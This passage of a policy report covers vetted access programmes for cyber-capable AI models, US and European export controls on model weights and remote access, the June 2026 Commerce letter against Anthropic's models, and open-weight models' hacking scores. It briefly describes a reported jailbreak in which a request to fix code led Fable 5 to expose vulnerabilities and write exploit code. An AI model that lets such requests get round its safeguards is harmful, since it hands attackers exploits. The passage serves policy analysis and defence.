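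In October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three tiers, all of which give access to Mythos models. Defense Access, which is open to individual applicants, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

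OpenAI's programme started as a small pilot. In April it was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. OpenAI selects members by their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission. Blue no longer reduces refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Red does, and individuals cannot apply for it. An independent researcher can therefore get weaker safeguards for defensive work on Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, but not on OpenAI's strongest model.

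Google launched Fairwind on 2 September, after announcing a pilot in July. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports more than 650 partners. Organisations apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

In early September, *Policy Pulse* complained that neither OpenAI nor Google had published eligibility criteria. The information they publish now is still too general for applicants to predict whether they will be accepted. Anthropic gives more specific reasons for refusal. For example, it considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. None of the three companies reports on its programme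 page how many applicants it has turned away.

### Sharing what Glasswing found

At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that they had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were members. But a partner that found a flaw in a widely used product could not freely warn the product's other users.

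In May, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic had started sending partners looser terms the week before, so his letter was not the only reason for the change. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, maintainers, journalists and the public. They must still allow time for a fix and avoid releasing details that would help an attacker.

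Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* attributes the looser terms to criticism that the old ones left smaller organisations exposed. The new terms helped, but they allow partners to share findings without requiring it. Some American banks were passing findings to community banks that had no access. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that members still see the results first and outsiders depend on those members.

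### The case for a head start

Staged access makes the most sense when the first users can protect many other people. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and everyone who installs that version benefits without using the model. Anthropic also describes a bank that used the model to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this mostly helped the bank and its customer. Makers of widely used software therefore have the strongest claim to early access.

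In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Flynn calls the time before attackers get such abilities an "adaptation window". If defenders will face attackers with these abilities anyway, they benefit from having a few months to search their own code for flaws first. Releasing the model to everyone at once would give attackers the same months.

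Withholding the model from everyone would be safer only if no rival were close to building a similar one. Ordinary safeguards are also a poor substitute for vetting, because they can also refuse defenders' requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 members of Glasswing were at most one in a thousand of those who would need them.

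The 100-million-person yardstick also favours large companies. A small firm whose software controls the pumps at a few dozen waterworks might never meet it, though an attack on that software could be very serious. The evidence required for Red Team Access can also be harder for small firms to provide. An established testing firm can qualify with one recent CVE credit in its own name, but a small firm without that or a similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

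*Policy Pulse* argues that private vetting lists leave out independent researchers, volunteer maintainers and small organisations that receive vulnerability reports. Anthropic's October tiers partly address this, since individuals can apply for Defense Access and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. But individuals cannot get the tier that covers exploit development, which honest researchers also need.

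Many small organisations could not use a powerful model even if they had one. A rural hospital may have nobody to run it or judge the results. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that other companies would build the model into security products. Customers would receive patches or alerts but could not give the model instructions. This is probably the best way to reach small organisations, though they have to pay for a product that includes the model. The approach also carries some risk, because an attacker could pose as a customer to obtain a list of flaws in popular open-source code.

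For open-source projects, Anthropic offers another $35 million in credits, partly to groups that help maintainers patch flaws. The credits cover model use but not maintainers' time, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Money for people to review and test fixes would help these maintainers more than another scan.

### When rivals catch up

Anthropic's lead over other developers was short, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in one of AISI's tests by May. Defenders kept their head start over attackers for longer because OpenAI also restricted risky requests. But based on AISI's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models, open-weight models may already match Mythos Preview's April level, and vetting cannot control who downloads them.

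Developers can give approved defenders early access to each new model, so defenders may stay a few months ahead. That lead protects users only if somebody uses the time to fix the flaws that defenders find.

Slow admission also wastes some of the lead. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. Faster checks would let in more defenders while the lead lasts, but would also admit more people who should not have access.

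### How far allied governments got access

Before the April launch of Mythos, Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, and the NSA received access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Britain's AISI could also test the model early.

Other allies waited longer. Capital Brief, citing the Financial Times, reports that the June expansion included Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, several EU countries, India, Japan and South Korea. It reportedly also included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

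ENISA did not start using Mythos immediately after the offer. *Anthropic opens Mythos* (heise online) reports that ENISA and Anthropic still had to agree on secure access, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June export order then cut ENISA off, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the preview.

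The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, three months after selected partners received it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI executive George Osborne had offered the Commission access while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it received Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

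Financial regulators mostly received information rather than access to the model. At the request of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic prepared to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally. British banks received a separate briefing in May. A regulator can learn from a briefing which risks are urgent but cannot use it to check a bank's software.

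### Should governments set the criteria?

Letting developers choose who gets access gives a few companies power over their own customers and competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access from the first day, but many smaller competitors did not. Developers also profit from controlled access, because they can sell a dangerous ability while limiting who gets it.

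Anthropic acknowledged in July that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application. A public authority could publish its criteria, hear appeals and give priority to a water utility that would bring a developer little revenue.

If the US government chooses who gets access, a European hospital's protection may depend on trade policy or a diplomatic dispute. Anthropic already reviews every Specialized Access application with the government and sets no target time for those reviews. After the June order, the government also approved a list of Mythos users. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the model transforms defence only if access stays reliable and uninterrupted.

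When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over such work. That body could set minimum criteria and hear appeals, while developers, who can see how people use the model, continued to check identities and monitor use. National cybersecurity agencies could nominate defenders in their own countries, including small operators and volunteer projects that an American company would not know about. Developers should publish how many applicants they accept and refuse, by country and type of organisation, so outsiders can see whom the system leaves unprotected.

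## How do export controls apply to model weights and to remote access?

Export controls let a government decide which foreigners may receive a technology. They have mostly covered things that move, such as machine tools, computer chips and blueprints. But a hosted model stays on the provider's computers while people in other countries use it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department nevertheless required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut them off for everyone.

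### How the American system works

Most civilian products with possible military uses fall under the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology" (the information needed to develop, produce or use an item).

An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code. BIS once gave model weights the code 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The exporter then checks whether the item's entry requires a licence for the destination country. An item with no entry can usually go almost anywhere without a licence. It still needs one if the destination is under embargo, the buyer is on a government blacklist, or the exporter knows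 the item will be used for certain military or weapons purposes.

BIS can also add a requirement for one company by sending it an is-informed letter, a private notice that a named item or transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A public rule often follows these letters.

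American export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If a French company buys a controlled American machine and ships it to Singapore, that is a re-export, and the company may need an American licence. It may also need one to transfer the machine to another company within France.

U.S. law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even if nothing leaves the country. For example, if a company in California shows such technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to India. The rule covers technology and source code (the version of a program that people can read), but not the compiled version that a computer runs. It treats green-card holders and refugees as Americans.

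Published technology and software mostly fall outside the regulations. Once a company has posted a design on a public website for anyone to download, it needs no licence when a foreigner downloads it. The government has made a few exceptions, such as some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns.

### The rule that put model weights on the list

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight" models, under the new code 4E091. The control applied to weights trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and required a licence to export them to any country, according to a summary on JD Supra.

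The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the rule extended US jurisdiction to some foreign-made weights through a "foreign direct product" rule, which covers things made abroad with American technology. The rule also warned American cloud companies to be careful when training a large model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company, since the customer might then send the weights abroad.

The rule required no licence for open-weight models, so a developer would have needed permission to give its weights to one company in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide. The Berkeley researcher Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that open-weight models were excluded because nobody can contain weights after publication. The exclusion left the rule with the same gap as the voluntary framework of August 2026.

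Companies never had to comply with the control on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told his officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury describes companies having to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office to rule on whether a press release could set a rule aside in this way. BIS finally deleted most of the rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

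According to Jared Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models fell below the rule's threshold, so the rule would probably have missed many of the models people worried about that year even if it had been enforced.

### Four ways of sharing a model

Suppose an American developer has a closed model and has received no letter about it. It could share the model with a foreigner in several ways:

| What the developer does | Is it an export? | Does it need a licence in December 2026? |
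|---|---|---|
| Sends the weights to a partner in Paris | Yes | Usually not, since weights have no entry on the list |
| Gives the weights to a French engineer in San Francisco | Probably, as a deemed export | Usually not, for the same reason |
| Publishes the weights | No | No |
| Answers prompts from a user in Paris | No, under the guidance Commerce has followed since 2009 | No |

If the partner were in Iran or worked for Chinese military intelligence, the developer would need a licence to send the weights. The government could quickly extend that requirement to a partner in Paris by sending the developer an is-informed letter.

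Whether giving the French engineer the weights is a deemed export depends on whether weights count as technology or software. The Diffusion Rule classed them as technology, so it would have been. Now that the rule's entry for weights is gone, a company could argue that they are more like compiled software, which the deemed-export rule does not cover, since people cannot read them and a computer runs them. Few companies would want to test that argument, because a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

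Publishing the weights is the easiest of these acts to classify while no BIS letter is in force. If BIS had told the developer that every transfer needed a licence and the developer then published the weights, BIS and the developer would probably disagree about whether the exclusion still applied.

### Why a foreign user's prompt is hard to call an export

When a user in Paris asks a hosted model to explain a bug, the user gets text back and the weights stay on the server. Reddie describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

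Commerce has dealt with the same question for ordinary software. In 2009 it advised that supplying computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Under its guidance, a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites a third opinion, from 2011, and says that companies have relied widely on all three, which are still on Commerce's website.

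The deemed-export rule also fits remote access poorly. It applies when a company "releases" technology to a foreign national, by letting them inspect it or by passing it on in speech or writing. Using a model reveals very little about its weights, although someone who collects enough of its answers can train another model to imitate it.

A model's answer can itself be subject to export controls. The Commerce Control List has an entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. If a model gives a customer abroad detailed instructions for developing such software, its provider may need a licence, as a human consultant would. This is a reason to screen particular answers, but it can't justify requiring a licence for unrelated requests from foreign customers, such as help with a spreadsheet.

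Commerce's guidance is only its own reading of the regulations, which it can change. It would have a reasonable policy argument for controlling remote access, since a foreign spy can do much the same damage with a rented model as with a stolen one. It is less clear whether Congress has given Commerce the power to do so.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Many members of Congress think that current export controls do not cover remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said during the debate that under the present rules "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). He and most other speakers had in mind Chinese companies renting American chips.

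The House text is broad enough to cover AI models too. It would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's access over a network to any item under US export jurisdiction, if the Commerce secretary finds that the item's use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The user only has to be in a different place from the item, so a foreign student in Boston who used a model on a server in Virginia would count as accessing it remotely.

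The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged senators to support it. The Senate's own version may be narrower. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy research institute IAPS, says the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A law about renting chips might not cover a company that sells answers from its own model.

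This bill is some evidence that Commerce lacks the power to restrict remote access, and a company fighting a remote-access order would cite it as proof. But courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and members of Congress sometimes vote for a bill to confirm a power they think an agency already has.

### The November rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict remote computing without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to keep companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from using American chips in third countries to train advanced models.

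The new rule requires a licence for the chips themselves, rather than declaring remote access an export. The requirement applies if the seller knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later wants to serve a large Chinese customer needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

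Chips are physical goods that BIS has controlled for years, so this rule has a much stronger legal basis than one about prompts. It also leaves the older guidance largely intact. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the exemption for cloud services without ending it. The rule addresses customers who rent large amounts of computing power, so it does not settle whether an American developer may let a foreigner use a hosted model. Five months earlier, Commerce had acted as if it already had the power to decide that question.

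### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for them; Anthropic shuts both off |
| 18 June | Four members of the House send Commerce twelve questions |
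| 26 June | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on Friday afternoon. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it required a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

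This wording follows the ordinary definitions of an export, which do not mention using a model over the internet. But Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating remote access as a "release", and Anthropic also took it to cover every foreign user. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so Anthropic's executives could have faced prison if the company had kept serving its customers on the disputed view that prompting a model does not export it.

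### What the letter relied on

The government did not publish the letter, so early reports about its legal basis were guesses. Just Security wrote that Commerce had probably used its power over items that could help develop weapons of mass destruction. Journalists and lawyers later saw the text, which gave two different grounds.

One is the 2018 Act's section on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including by informing a single company, so an is-informed letter is a proper way to impose them. But the section applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment, and Commerce is not known to have put Mythos 5 or Fable 5 through one. In Reuters's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, an export control expert said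 Commerce had never used this power before.

The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that concern, given what the models could do, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on it. The risk that Chinese intelligence might get hold of a model is a reason to control access in China, and perhaps in places where China often buys through middlemen, but a much weaker reason to block ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

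Spies lie about where they are, so a list of countries would be easy to evade. Commerce could make that argument, but it would justify a worldwide licence for almost anything a spy might want. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The letter therefore seems defensible as applied to the weights and the employees who handle them, but hard to defend as applied to ordinary customers.

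### The reported bypass

The letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, but it was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the issue with the White House.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) came out the same evening. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic also said no safeguard in the industry stops every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

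Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. The bypass had exposed several vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which the first statement did not mention. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material. Three of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

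These results are fairly strong evidence that this bypass gave attackers nothing new, but they are less informative about whether somebody could have extended it. A government official who hears that a safeguard failed three days after launch might reasonably fear a worse failure the following week. Anthropic's outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but the company expected that someone eventually would.

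More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June. Many presumably wanted to keep using the models, but they were also qualified to judge the bypass.

Officials gave other reasons too. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. That is a reason to delay access for Americans and foreigners alike. Transformer concludes that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export law because it was available. The timing and breadth of the letter fit this explanation, but officials have not confirmed it.

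Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says the government also worried that one of the partners Anthropic gave early access to Mythos 5, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. This concern matches the letter's stated ground better than the bypass does. But Commerce could have required a licence for that partner alone, which is how it normally uses is-informed letters.

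The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both accounts could be true if the testers and the White House wanted different things.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, in which he cited "significant progress". It lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies,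 and Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

Fable 5 remained under export control, so a French employee of a listed company could not use it but could use a version with fewer safeguards that runs on the same model. Lifting controls on only one of the two products would have made no sense if Commerce had been controlling the weights as an item. In practice, Commerce was deciding who could use which service.

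Four days later Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because Executive Order 14409 had disclaimed any preclearance of models four weeks earlier.

Before the withdrawal, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old safeguards did. The settlement therefore made the product less useful to ordinary users.

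Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle
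- to set up teams and reserve computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing, and the company presented all of it as voluntary. But Lutnick's second letter listed Anthropic's promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" among the reasons for easing the controls. A company whose main product is off the market would find it hard to refuse that kind of cooperation.

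The most useful result for other developers may be a proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would have scored low on at least the first measure. With an agreed scale in early June, Anthropic and Commerce could have discussed those ratings, which are more definite than the question of whether the model was safe.

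### The missing review

The departments of State, Defense and Energy can normally review applications for export licences, but they had no such role in the June letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different process from licences.

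He was probably right about is-informed letters in general, since their purpose is to stop a shipment before it leaves. But his point doesn't settle whether Commerce went through the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology, because an exemption from licence review does not cover that process. Four House members, two Democrats and two Republicans, had asked about this on 18 June in a letter included in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked why, if Commerce had not followed the process, it thought it could skip it.

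The members also asked which tests supported the finding, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the controls lifted. They requested an answer by 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter.

Kessler gave part of an answer at the hearing, saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments happen at CAISI, Commerce's centre for testing AI models. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. His explanation seems at odds with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the experts Kessler cited thought well of the safeguards that the letter treated as inadequate. But they may have reached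 that view only after 12 June, and Commerce has not published their assessment.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government now sets major policies in private letters to single companies instead of in rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the process in the June executive order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the capabilities that concern it and publish a temporary entry on the control list, so that every developer would know whether its model was covered.

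Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, also sued the government, arguing that the letter went beyond what the law allows. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The withdrawal of the controls may also have left the court with nothing to decide. If so, Commerce's claim to power over remote access remains untested, and the department can make it again.

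### Was Anthropic singled out?

Anthropic and the administration were already in a serious dispute. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks failed, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could endanger the armed forces. Reuters describes that step as retaliation, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the June letter was also retaliation.

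The suspicion has some support. Commerce acted against one developer over an ability that several other models shared, according to Anthropic's tests. It is not known to have sent a letter about those models. It gave Anthropic little evidence and published none.

There is also evidence that the controls were not meant to punish Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and gains nothing from hurting it. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, so officials had a reason to watch it more closely. Two weeks later, they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, though without a letter. And the controls lasted 18 days, which would be short if the government wanted to cripple the company.

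Real security fears, made worse by distrust between the administration and Anthropic, explain the events at least as well as revenge does. According to Axios, the administration complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Officials who already disliked the company may have been quicker to believe this. Nobody outside the government can rule out a worse motive while the evaluation stays secret. That is a good reason for Congress to require written findings whenever Commerce sends such a letter.

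### Why Anthropic could not block only foreigners

Anthropic said, probably correctly, that it could not block foreign nationals without also blocking Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but not their citizenship, so it can't tell a German tourist in Chicago from a local, or an American in Berlin from a German. A credit card shows where the bank is, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship either. A passport shows that someone is foreign, but not whether they hold a green card, which would exempt them. When a business builds the model into its own product, the provider may see only the business's account and know nothing about the product's thousands of users.

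The number of users makes this worse. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If an employee took one minute to check each passport, checking 100 million would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work. Software could do most of the checking faster, but there was no time to set it up on a Friday evening when criminal penalties already applied.

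Anthropic could have applied for licences through BIS's online system. That works for a company with a few known foreign buyers, but not for a public service whose customers sign up in a minute and may never return.

The second letter avoided the problem by listing approved organisations and allowing their foreign employees access, so nobody had to check each person's passport. The November rule on chips is similar in that it depends on where a customer's company has its headquarters. A provider can look up a company's ownership in advance, and it rarely changes. Shell companies can still hide the real owner, but this problem and its remedies are well known.

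Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that assess users' nationality. Identity checks are already routine for the small group with access to the strongest hacking tools, and adding a citizenship check would not be hard. Checking the public's citizenship would mean collecting passports even from people who only want help with everyday tasks. This would create a large store of identity documents that criminals could steal, and a determined spy could still use an American's account.

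If Commerce wants to restrict foreign access again, it should name countries or organisations and give providers a few days to comply, because an order that covers every foreigner and takes effect immediately would force a public service to shut down.

### Dual-use rules in Europe and Britain

The EU and the UK also require licences to export listed goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. EU countries share a list, but each country issues its own licences. A 2025 update to that list added quantum computers and advanced chips but not model weights.

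Emailing controlled weights abroad would be an export under both EU and UK law. Both exempt technology in the public domain, so published weights could normally be exported without a licence. They differ most clearly from American law in how they treat foreign staff. Neither has a general deemed-export rule, so a researcher in Paris or London can usually share controlled technology with a foreign colleague in the same building. Narrower rules apply to some technical assistance and to help with weapons of mass destruction.

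The EU's wording may reach a little further on remote access than the US wording. Its definition of an export includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU. That clearly covers a file that someone abroad can download. It is uncertain whether it also covers a model that people abroad can use but not download, because they receive only the model's outputs.

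European governments also have something like an is-informed letter. They can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a licence because it may be used for weapons of mass destruction, for example, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. Britain extended its military-use rule to China in 2022. These powers depend on a particular use or destination, so they would be a poor basis for stopping every foreigner from using a chatbot. EU countries can also impose further national controls for public security, which a government might use to stop a model.

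The European Commission said in response to the June letter that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. The Commission has no direct say in American licensing. A European hospital that depends on an American model can lose access to it because of a letter that neither the hospital nor its government has a right to see.

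## Can export controls keep these capabilities from adversaries?

An export control on an AI model is worthwhile if it denies an adversary the model's abilities, or delays the adversary long enough for defenders to fix the flaws the model can find. Controls can no longer realistically keep most hacking abilities from adversaries permanently, because models that anyone can download acquire them within months. A control's value therefore depends on how many months it adds and how much defenders fix in that time.

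### How far behind are open-weight models?

Britain's AISI and the research group Epoch AI have both paired leading open-weight models with closed models that scored about the same on hacking tests. All the open-weight models in the table are Chinese.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 |
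| GLM-5.2 (June) | The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Epoch AI's cyber index | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 4 to 5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | AISI's newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 |

The gap was wider in 2025, at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch's figure for GLM-5.3 is larger than the one in the table, apparently because Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, counts back from October, when Epoch published its comparison, instead of from GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the index scores come from only a few tests.

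The result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the most relevant to export controls because it can be compared with that of Mythos 5, one of the two models that Commerce restricted in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. If Commerce had kept its June controls and they had worked perfectly, they would have kept this level of ability from adversaries for about five months.

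The gap also varies by skill. In July AISI and its American counterpart CAISI jointly tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 did better at moving through a network, reaching step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the best American models. An open-weight model may therefore put a company's data at risk even if it still cannot break into a well-built browser by itself.

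That weakness may already be shrinking. *GLM-5.3*, published by the Chinese developer Z.ai with its August model, reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on exploitation tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

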